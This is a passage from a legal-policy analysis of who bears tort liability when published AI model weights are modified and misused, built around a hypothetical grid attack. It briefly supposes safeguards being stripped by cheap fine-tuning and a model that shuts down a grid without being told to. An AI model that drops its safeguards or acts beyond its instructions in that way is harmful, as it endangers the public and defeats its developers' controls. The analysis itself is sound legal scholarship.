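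A developer can put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model's output or its weights. If the watermark depends on special software for generating text, someone running downloaded weights can switch it off. Signals built into the weights last longer, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for attributing content can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model. B, C and E all involve fine-tuning. A developer also has little commercial reason to fix this, since it is easier to sue a developer whose model can be traced.

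If the police seize D's computer and find the derivative, tracing its origin becomes much easier. Statistical tests can compare its weights with A's and estimate whether the two models were trained independently. A single comparison takes little compute, but searching every model on Hugging Face would take millions of them. The tests are also less reliable for blended models, models trained to imitate another model's answers, and models whose origins have been deliberately hidden. Download records, cloud bills and D's messages might be more useful than any of these techniques.

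If the operator can only narrow the source to several models, it might rely on the asbestos cases. Medical experts often cannot determine whose fibres caused a worker's cancer, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* records that a court rejected the argument that the worker must pass the but-for test for each manufacturer's product. But those workers had been exposed to the products of the companies they sued. An operator that cannot show D ever used A's model has a much weaker claim against A.

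## Fault or strict liability: which standard should apply to the original developer?

Even if the grid operator proves that D used B's copy of A's model, it must still show why A should pay. Under negligence, it must show that A was careless, and under product liability, that A's model was defective. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, it need show neither, but it must persuade the court that publishing such a model is one of those activities, as blasting with dynamite is.

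### What the operator would have to prove

| Standard | What the operator must prove about A | A's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A failed to take reasonable care, for example by publishing a model it knew to be dangerous without its safeguards | A tested the model properly, and publishing it was reasonable |
| Product liability | The model is a product, A distributed it commercially, and it was defective when A released it | Software is not a product, A gave it away, or B altered it |
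| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Releasing the model was such an activity, and the attack came from the danger that made it one | The danger lay in what B and D did, not in the release |

Every standard also requires causation, so A can argue under any of them that D would have used a rival's model.

Only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, also co-wrote the 2024 article by van der Merwe and colleagues. He notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes commercially. If A published its weights to win business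 for its other services, the operator could argue that this was commercial distribution. If A had no commercial motive, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply.

Product liability for design flaws is close to negligence, although it is often called strict. Many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the operator would normally have to point to a safer design that A could have used. That would be hard, because people can cheaply remove every safeguard now available for published weights. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, a test that fits poorly when the victim never used the product.

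*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) explains that an activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting and crop dusting qualify. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that training the largest models is plainly not in common usage, but he expects courts to hesitate before putting any kind of software development in this category.

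A has a further defence, because courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who supply them. Ramakrishnan cites the American Law Institute's comment that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. A court could easily say the same of A's weights. Ramakrishnan adds that the more developers release models with dangerous abilities, the harder it will be to call the activity uncommon. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, favours strict liability but concedes that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with injuries and damaged property, not financial loss or stolen data. Burnt-out transformers would be covered, but a shop's lost sales during the blackout might not be. Strict liability for A would therefore probably need a new statute.

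### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, like the owner of a pet tiger, who must pay for a bite however carefully they kept the animal. His main reason is that nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe. Under negligence, a court can fault a developer only for omitting a precaution that somebody can identify. If nobody has thought of the right precaution yet, the developer owes nothing and has less reason to look for it. Under strict liability, the developer saves money by reducing the risk in any way it can.

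The choice of standard probably matters more in C's case than in B's. A developer that knowingly publishes a model able to attack a power grid, with safeguards that cost $300 to remove, could well lose under either standard. But if A's tests gave it good reason to think that $2 million of training could not produce such a model, and C then produced one, A would probably win a negligence suit. Weil would still make A pay, because he wants developers to be liable even where nobody can prove that they could have foreseen the dangerous capability.

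Weil's reasoning fits B's case less well. He is mostly concerned with systems that have abilities and behaviour their makers cannot predict or control, but B's copy did what D told it to, using an ability that A could have measured before release.

He also argues that negligence makes the link between carelessness and harm too hard to prove. If A's fault was skipping a test, the operator must show that the test would have changed what A did. Under strict liability, the operator would only have to connect the model to the attack. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In one case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and had last been seen hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although it could have denied them for lack of proof that a search would have saved him. Still,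 the operator could not count on a court to relax the proof in its case.

Weil also objects, in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence law covers how carefully people carry out an activity and not whether they should do it at all. A driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that careless. Ramakrishnan answers that courts do find it negligent to go ahead with something too dangerous. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is the stronger one for published weights, because A's decision to release them was a single, deliberate choice that a jury can judge without deciding how much AI development there ought to be.

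### Would strict liability deter useful releases?

Weil regards the effect on innovation as the best argument against strict liability. He answers that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable.

This is true only if the developer collects enough of the benefit. Suppose that publishing A's weights creates $50 million in benefits and, as in the earlier example, adds $6 million of expected harm. A receives only $2 million of the benefits, because most go to researchers and companies that pay A nothing. Publication would leave society $44 million better off, but under strict liability A would expect to lose $4 million, so it keeps the weights to itself. A court applying negligence should find publication reasonable, so A can publish.

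This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. It is strongest for a model that A gives away, since a developer that charges for access collects more of the value it creates. Weil would make up the difference with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy leaves A with the same reason to hold back any particular model or ability that might lead to a lawsuit. The government would have to subsidise specific abilities in specific circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise, and no legislature is likely to set up such a scheme soon. The numbers above also make negligence look better than it is, because they depend on juries getting the weighing right. A developer that expects juries to make mistakes will sometimes withhold a model it could reasonably publish.

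In an example from Ramakrishnan that resembles E's case, a developer supplies its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had no such reason.

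Strict liability can also work badly when the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of owing nothing. To address the problem of defendants who cannot pay, Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Those measures would help, though insurers will cover only a limited amount. D's $600 million attack might bankrupt A if A were a startup, but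 not if it were one of the largest technology companies.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine and the limits of lawsuits

Ramakrishnan accepts that proving carelessness can be too hard for some victims. He proposes that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The idea resembles an old rule of negligence law that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

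This would probably not help the grid operator much. One definition of a malfunction he suggests is behaviour that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and breaking into a power grid would fit. But the doctrine makes sense only where the behaviour is good evidence of the developer's carelessness. B had trained the copy to comply and D ordered the attack, so the copy's obedience is weak evidence that A was careless. The evidence would be much stronger if A's unmodified model had attacked the grid as soon as D asked.

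Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse and modification "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he does not settle how far their liability should extend. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many lawsuits over misuse and modification early so that the fear of being sued does not suppress useful releases.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that lawsuits of any kind are not enough. The prospect of being sued discourages developers from testing for risks, and it may also favour riskier releases. A hosted service keeps logs that could connect A's model to an attack, whereas a downloaded copy may leave no such record, so A is harder to sue if it publishes the weights. Under negligence, a jury can counter this incentive by holding it against A that it chose the more dangerous kind of release without good reason, but strict liability offers no such check.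 He suggests that legislatures might impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms or to hire independent evaluators, but he concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed as well.

For published weights, these arguments favour negligence as the general rule, mainly because it lets a court consider benefits that the developer does not receive. The case for negligence is weaker for catastrophes, where the damage is enormous and the developer holds most of the evidence.

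### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft law for state legislatures to adopt. The act would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, which would overcome the doctrinal obstacles a court would face. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence or a defect when the relevant decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs".

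The bill covers only catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. D's $600 million attack is below the property threshold but should qualify as a disruption of infrastructure. The operator could itself sue A, whereas only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047.

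The bill would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of them, or from any model derived from them, during the five years after release. This would apply only to frontier developers, defined as those that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develop, maintain or control a model capable of catastrophe. Users, hosts, universities and smaller companies that modify models would be exempt unless they were affiliated with such a developer, though they could still be liable under other law.

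| Modifier | SB 1047, as its supporters read it | The institute's bill |
|---|---|---|
| B | A owes reasonable care, B has no duties | A is strictly liable, B is exempt |
| C | A owes reasonable care, C has no duties | A is strictly liable if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, C is exempt |
| E | E becomes a developer with duties of its own | A is strictly liable if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, E is exempt |

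B's modification was plainly foreseeable, so the main remaining question in that case is causation. In C's case, foreseeability would be disputed. A would offer its tests as evidence that nobody could have expected a catastrophe from $2 million of training, and the court would have to hear much of the argument about A's conduct that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

The institute's draft differs most from SB 1047 in how it treats E. E used 4×10^25 operations, enough to make it a developer under SB 1047 but well below the institute's threshold. E spent $15 million retraining the model and was in the best position to test the result, yet it would escape strict liability, while A would be strictly liable for work it never saw. The institute wants to protect small companies from liability that larger ones push onto them, but E hardly needs that protection. The threshold is in square brackets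 in the draft, so a state could choose a lower one.

The definition depends on a company's history as well as on the model in question. If C had once trained a large model, it would seem to count as a frontier developer. Its $2 million of work on A's model could then make it strictly liable alongside A, while E, which spent far more, would still be exempt.

The time limit is unclear too. The bill's general rule makes frontier developers strictly liable for *all* catastrophic harm from their models, and it counts the maker of a base model among those responsible for a derivative. Taken alone, that rule would make A liable for B's copy indefinitely, whether or not the harm was foreseeable, and the clause on published weights would add nothing. A court would probably apply the more specific clause, but the drafters should have made this explicit. Neither the bill nor the summary explains why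 the period is five years. A fixed period would help A buy insurance, and few criminals will prefer a model that old to a newer one, but the weights will work just as well after the period ends.

The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and require the victim to show a defect. A would escape liability only by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way A could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The defence excludes changes that A should have known its release would enable, so A could not use it for B's work but arguably could for C's and E's. The bill also defines a frontier developer as someone who passes the computing threshold *or* develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. Because the definition uses "or" rather than "and", E would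 be a manufacturer as well as A, and B might be too on a literal reading.

### Should a developer owe less care for a model it gives away?

A earns nothing directly from the copies that B, C and E download, and it may have published the model partly out of generosity. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), law professor Bryan Choi rejects these as reasons to exempt a developer from liability. He compares an exemption for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits until courts largely abandoned it. A charity that runs over a pedestrian now has to pay like anyone else. Choi thinks a gift of code or of a model may be generous and very useful, but the giver should still have to take due care. His argument therefore supports a negligence standard rather than strict liability.

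The best reply draws on the history in Choi's own paper, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), which compares donated software to donated food and blood. Choi explains that a donor's charitable purpose made no difference under the common law, but that legislatures later gave donors limited protection. In 1996, for instance, Congress limited food donors' liability to encourage donations, as Munger recounts in an article on food waste. A legislature could reasonably do the same for AI, because people who give something away get little in return, and even a small risk of being sued can stop them.

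This is a reasonable argument for a statute, but it doesn't show that A's duty should be lower. Donated food mainly endangers the people who choose to eat it, whereas the grid operator never accepted anything from A. Many companies also publish weights for commercial reasons. A court can already weigh the public benefits of the release when deciding whether A was careless, so a lower standard would count them twice. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) likewise argues that open models should meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

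The European Union also makes strict liability depend on commercial supply. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply counts as commercial if the developer charges for the software or, in most cases, asks for personal data in return. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defect, not the software's original developer. A might not qualify for the exemption even if it had no commercial motive, because the directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and share, and some open-weight licences restrict all three. Only individuals can claim under the directive,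 so the grid operator could not use it, but a household whose appliances the attack destroyed could bring a claim.

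## Apportioning liability between the original developer and the modifier

If a court finds A careless, it still has to decide how much A owes, because C and D also helped cause the blackout. Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame. Suppose that in C's case the jury puts 20% on A for publishing a model it knew others could cheaply make dangerous, 30% on C for letting D steal the retrained copy, and 50% on D for the attack. A's share of the $600 million loss is then $120 million, C's is $180 million and D's is $300 million. A real jury might choose very different figures.

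D will probably never pay anything, because D is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages or impossible to find. C may be judgment-proof too, since a firm that can afford a $2 million training project may not have $180 million. So who covers a share that nobody can collect matters more to the operator than the percentages do.

### Who covers a missing share

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The operator collects $120 million from A and $180 million from C, and loses D's $300 million. If C is bankrupt as well, the operator loses $480 million. (Older cases can mislead here. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws* (2018), "several liability" came to mean liability for a fraction only in the wake of the tort-reform movement, which campaigned to limit lawsuits.)

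Under joint and several liability, the operator can collect the whole $600 million from any one of the three, and would choose A. A could then sue the other wrongdoers for contribution, which is reimbursement of what it paid beyond its own share. If C is solvent and the court splits D's missing share between A and C in proportion to their fault, A pays $240 million and C pays $360 million. If C is bankrupt, the right to contribution is worthless and A bears the full $600 million.

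The American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability* calls this rule neither fair nor rational, because a defendant with 5% of the responsibility can end up paying for everything. In *Sills*, for example, a case described in Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, a car passenger suffered permanent brain damage in an accident. The jury put 22% of the responsibility on the city of Los Angeles, whose untrimmed bushes had blocked the driver's view. The driver was judgment-proof, so the city paid the entire $2.16 million.

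But under several liability, the victim bears the missing share. The percentages also measure relative blame, not separate pieces of the damage. If D could not have attacked without A's model, A's carelessness was a cause of the whole blackout, not just a fifth of it. It seems fairer for a careless developer to bear the loss than for a blameless grid operator to do so.

The operator might also be partly at fault. According to Best Lawyers, some states take a middle course and spread an insolvent party's share among everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to fault. Suppose the jury put 10% on the operator for leaving a known flaw unrepaired, and only 40% on D. If neither C nor D could pay, A would owe $400 million and the operator would absorb $200 million.

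CLM quotes a survey of the states that found pure joint and several liability in decline by 2012. California's voters restricted it in 1986, partly in reaction to *Sills*. Defendants there now owe only their own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, but a solvent defendant may still have to pay all the economic damages. That reform would do little to help A, because burnt-out transformers and lost revenue are economic losses.

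### Dividing the blame with a criminal

States also disagree about whether D should get a percentage at all. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, found that most courts facing the question refused to weigh one defendant's intentional wrong against another's negligence, though a growing minority did so. In her main example, Teena Brandon reported a rape to a Nebraska county sheriff, who made no effort to arrest the two attackers. They murdered Brandon within the week. When Brandon's mother sued, the trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the non-economic damages to the murderers, which reduced a loss of about $86,000 to a judgment of about $17,000. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division, holding that the state's statute did not allow it.

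Courts that refuse to compare a careless defendant's fault with a criminal's often reason that a defendant should not be able to reduce its liability by pointing to the crime it had a duty to guard against. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment (2000) reaches a similar result in another way. The jury assigns the criminal a percentage of the responsibility, but anyone who carelessly failed to protect the victim from that specific risk must cover the criminal's share as well as their own.

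In 2013 a victim's estate asked Indiana's highest court to adopt the Restatement rule, which would have made the owner of business premises pay the attacker's share of the damages. The court refused, according to *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013). Indiana had abolished joint and several liability in such cases and gave defendants no right of contribution, so the owner would have had no way to recover that payment. The court added that a jury may blame a careless owner more than the criminal, for example if the owner created the opportunity for the crime.

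Some legislatures have since changed the law further in defendants' favour. Florida's courts used to refuse the comparison, but a 2023 statute requires juries in suits against commercial property owners to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury (Florida Senate's *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties*, 2025). Georgia acted in 2025, after a jury awarded $45 million to a man shot in a pharmacy car park. The jury put 95% of the blame on the pharmacy, 5% on the victim and none on the unidentified gunman (Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*). Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) describes a new presumption that most of the fault belongs to the person who actually caused the injury. If the jury doesn't assign the criminal a reasonable share, the judge must order a new trial, according to Shook,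 Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*.

These statutes protect property owners, so A could not rely on them, but a legislature could easily write a similar one for AI developers. Without such a statute, the reasoning against comparing fault applies fairly well to A, because D's attack is the kind of risk that would have made the release careless.

The table applies four rules to the same verdict of 20%, 30% and 50%. It assumes that the operator is blameless, that C was also careless about the risk of crime, and that A and C divide any extra burden in proportion to their fault.

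| Rule | D cannot pay | Neither C nor D can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability, with D given a share | A $120m, C $180m, operator loses $300m | A $120m, operator loses $480m |
| Several liability, with D left out of the division | A $240m, C $360m | A $240m, operator loses $360m |
| Restatement rule (A and C also cover D's share) | A $240m, C $360m | A $420m, operator loses $180m |
| Joint and several liability | A $240m, C $360m | A $600m |

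When only A can pay, the amount it owes varies fivefold depending on the rule, even if the jury assigns it the same share of fault. The jury's percentages matter much less. If the jury doubled A's share to 40% and reduced D's to match, A's liability would rise from $120 million to $240 million under the first rule and stay at $600 million under the last.

Under several liability, then, A's lawyers will spend much of the trial blaming D, even if D is absent. California's jury instructions include people who never appear in court among those who may share the fault (Justia's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants*). But the California Supreme Court (2020) held that an intentional wrongdoer cannot reduce non-economic damages by pointing to other people's negligence. In that case, a sheriff's deputy bore 20% of the responsibility for a man's death, and the trial court had ordered him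 to pay the full $8 million (Midpage). The same rule would apply to C if it had built its model for criminals on purpose.

### Blaming the model

A might also try to argue that the model caused the harm autonomously. California's AB 316 bars that argument for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The bar applies equally to A, C and D, but it does not make any of them liable or set out how to divide the damages.

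The statute expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. A can still argue that D would have used another model, that nobody could have foreseen what C achieved, or that C and D deserve most of the blame. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition hardly affects the standing example, because D ordered the attack. It would matter if D had told the model only to steal customer records and the model had shut down the grid without being told to.

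### Contribution under the Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's draft act on catastrophic harm, which would impose strict liability, makes all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain leaves out anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to count it as a proximate cause. A developer that has paid can seek contribution from the others, and the court would consider three things:

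- how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm
- how far each contributed to the "deployment configuration", the set-up in which the harm occurred
- how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function

Suppose C had once trained a frontier model, which would bring it within the bill. C's work came later than A's and was aimed at hacking, so the last factor would increase C's share. The capability factor is harder to apply, because the attack needed both A's general model and C's specialised training. The deployment factor might not apply to A or C, since D connected the model to its tools. The bill gives the factors no weights, and none of them depends on who was careless. Even if A had tested thoroughly and C had left its model on an unprotected server, the court would still divide liability by causal contribution,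 which experts have no reliable way to measure.

Typically, C would be a smaller company, which the bill exempts. With no other frontier developer to share the liability, A would owe the whole $600 million. The bill preserves C's liability under other law, so A might recover part of the money through the state's general rules on contribution, but the draft doesn't address whether it could. The bill also voids contracts that would make C reimburse A. This protection is reasonable for a small firm that used the model as supplied, but much less so for one that added the dangerous skill.

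### Testing the model before and after modification

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a more concrete way to allocate responsibility, based on European law. They would run the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier alone is liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable, and if both contributed, both may be jointly and severally liable. In one example, a company turns a general model into a chatbot that assesses car insurance applications, and the chatbot discriminates. If the unmodified model discriminates in the same way, the company can recover whatever it had to pay from the original developer.

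This test works well for accidental faults like that one, and it is easy to apply when weights are published, since anyone can obtain the original for comparison. For deliberate misuse it gives odd results. In C's case the original model cannot carry out the attack, so A pays nothing, even if A's own tests had shown that C's project would succeed. In B's case the original refuses, so under a literal reading of the test B alone would be liable, although A's weights already contained the ability to attack. Hacker and Holweg do not rely on the test alone, and say that developers may also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. A better comparison for B's case would use a copy of A's model with only the refusals removed, which would show whether A had supplied the ability.

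Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer, though not for defects in parts they left alone. Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as substantial if it used at least a third of the original training computation or significantly changed the model's risks. E used only a fifth, but would qualify if its retraining made the model more dangerous. B spent only $300 but would also qualify, because Hacker and Holweg regard removing safeguards by changing the weights as typically substantial. Holding a modifier liable as a manufacturer does little for the people harmed, however, if the modifier is anonymous and has no money.

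Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would also move responsibility towards modifiers. Zhang argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, when it reconfigures what the model can do. Zhang would base liability on who could control the result. Modifiers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, be separately liable for the data they use, and have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective test would determine whether they should have foreseen new capabilities. Zhang lists "liability fragmentation" among the dangers that fine-tuning creates, along with compounded bias, capabilities that spill over and models that don't suit their deployment. Zhang thinks the EU has begun to move in this direction, while China's rules on generative AI lack a specific way of attributing responsibility.

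The proposal suits C and E, who chose their data and could test the resulting models. The record-keeping duty would also help the operator prove C's part in the attack. It would do almost nothing about B, who will not keep records that a future plaintiff could use.

### What happens when the law regulates only the modifier

Putting all the duties on modifiers could also change how original developers behave. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied this with a game-theoretic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). In the model, one firm develops a general-purpose technology and a specialist firm adapts it. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, and the firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. If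 either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue evenly and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875. If the developer added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

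Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls almost to zero. The product's safety level ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. By the same formulas, a weaker requirement of 0.38 would cut safety by nearly a quarter, because the developer would still find it profitable to stop contributing.

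Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule will backfire unless one firm takes all the revenue. A weak rule is one that requires less safety than the firms would have reached anyway. They also found backfiring in simulations where the firms invested in performance as well as safety. Regulating both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

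This is a good argument against exempting original developers when they work with commercial partners, but it applies much less to B, C and D. The specialist in the model can only add safety or leave it unchanged, whereas B pays $300 to remove it. Both firms in the model earn more from a safer product, but D does not want a safer product. In the model, the specialist also obeys the regulator. And A has no agreement to share revenue with people who download its weights. If A's share of the revenue is zero, the formulas predict that it will invest nothing in safety even without regulation, so a rule aimed at modifiers could not reduce its investment. The model leaves out other reasons a real developer has to invest, such as its reputation.

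The model also does not compare ways of dividing damages. Laufer writes in the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the research does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### Who could have prevented the attack most cheaply?

Economists who study liability often want to place it on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. B could have avoided it at no cost by leaving the safeguards alone, and D by not attacking. But the threat of damages does little to deter people who have no money or expect never to be found. In B's case, a lawsuit can influence only A, which could have tested the model without its refusals and withheld the weights, and perhaps the operator, which could have repaired its systems.

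C, by contrast, was better placed than A to prevent the harm. C knew which skill it was adding, could test the finished model, and could have kept it on a secure computer for far less than the $2 million it spent on training. To get the same protection, A would have had to run an experiment as large as C's project or withhold its model from everybody. E was also better placed than A. If C or E is solvent, it should usually bear most of the loss.

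Laufer objects to asking which single actor is best placed to prevent harm, because safety depends on several firms and a rule for one changes what the others do. Joint and several liability partly meets this objection, since it can hold both A and C responsible, and a solvent C still has to pay its share through contribution. The institute's bill would weaken the pressure on C by exempting it.

The division of damages also affects which precautions A takes. Suppose A could spend $3 million to cut the chance of a $600 million attack from 2% to 1%. This precaution is worth the money because it avoids $6 million of expected damage. Under several liability, a careless A with a 20% share faces an expected bill of $2.4 million (2% of $120 million), so a developer that thought only about money would skip the precaution. If A had to cover everyone's share, the expected bill would be $12 million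 and it would take the precaution.

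## Safe harbors: when modification should end the original developer's responsibility

Under any of these rules for dividing damages, A cannot know in advance how much it will owe, because the amount depends on a jury's view of the release and on who else can pay. A legislature could give A more certainty with a safe harbor, a rule that frees a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Modification can affect such a rule in two opposite ways.

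Under a lapsing harbor, A earns protection, for example by having an independent body certify its model, and loses it for any copy that somebody has changed. A is then back under ordinary law, where the grid operator must still prove negligence to hold A liable. Under a cut-off, A is responsible for its model until a large enough modification ends that responsibility. SB 1047, as its supporters read it, had a cut-off that E would have crossed but B and C would not.

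B's $300 modification would therefore hurt A under a lapsing harbor and could help A under a cut-off. A proposal that "the harbor ends when someone modifies the model" is clearly a lapsing harbor, but people often defend it with arguments for a cut-off, such as the unfairness of blaming A for B's work.

### Six possible triggers

Williams and colleagues list tests that a regulator could use to decide which modifiers should have legal duties. They think a good test should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. A legislature could use the same tests to decide when the original developer stops being responsible, although Williams and colleagues do not propose this.

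The table shows each trigger as a cut-off. D is liable in every case, and the operator can also sue B, C or E for their own carelessness, so a trigger affects only whether the operator can sue A too.

| What ends A's responsibility | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending over $10 million on the modification | A and B | A and C | E only |
| Deliberately removing safeguards | B only | A and C, unless C also trained away refusals | A and E, unless E also trained away refusals |
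| A measured gain in hacking ability | A and B, if the test ignores refusals | C only | E only, if its model is a better hacker |
| Five years since release | A and B, later B only | A and C, later C only | A and E, later E only |
| A change of purpose | Disputed | Probably C only | Disputed |
| Any modification at all | B only | C only | E only |

Money and computing power are fairly easy to measure, but they track the effort behind a modification rather than its danger. Williams and colleagues note that both measures miss the removal of safeguards, which takes little of either. The best argument for using them as a cut-off is that a modifier with $15 million to spend can probably be found and probably has some insurance, so the operator still has somebody to sue once A is no longer responsible. Much depends on where the cut-off is set. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines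 treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and E's one-fifth falls below that.

Removing safeguards is a better sign of danger, and B's modification would meet that test. But using it as the cut-off would excuse A when the modification was the one it could most easily predict, and would give A less reason to make its safeguards hard to remove. A would still be responsible if D tricked the original model into helping, but not if B had removed the safeguards first.

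A measured gain in capability comes closest to what matters, but someone can test for it only after the modification has been made. The result also depends on the baseline. As with the before-and-after test that Hacker and Holweg propose, B's copy is more fairly compared with a version of A's model that has only lost its refusals, which leaves A responsible for the abilities it built. Even so, this trigger would free A of responsibility in C's case, whatever A's own tests had shown.

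A time limit, such as the five years in the Future of Life Institute's draft act, is the simplest trigger to apply, but it does not depend on what the modifier did.

Ending the developer's responsibility when a model's purpose changes makes sense for a model built to do one job. If a company publishes a model for booking hotels and somebody retrains it to give medical advice, the company has a good claim not to be responsible for the advice. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to depart from, and B's copy does everything the original did while refusing less. If D's attack counted as a change of purpose, A would escape responsibility whenever the user was a criminal, and the definition would settle the dispute in A's favour.

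### When the cheapest modification is the most dangerous

B spent the least of the three modifiers, so a spending threshold keeps A responsible for B's copy. This is defensible, since A's model already had the skills to attack the grid. But the threshold also leaves A responsible for the modifiers it has the least chance of identifying, while releasing it from responsibility for the large companies it might have dealt with.

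If any modification ended A's responsibility, the operator would be left with a $600 million loss and claims against B and D, neither of whom can pay. The rule would also be easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that regulations forbid the developer itself to do. A could similarly have a friendly firm make a trivial change and publish the changed copy in A's place. One remedy they mention is to hold whoever has economic authority over the work responsible, whichever company carries it out.

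No threshold solves both problems if crossing it both gives the modifier duties and frees the original developer. A statute can separate these effects. B could acquire duties as soon as it removed the safeguards, while A remained answerable for publishing a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. A's responsibility could then end only where a modifier had supplied the dangerous ability and was able to pay for the harm. E might meet both conditions, but B never does.

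### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

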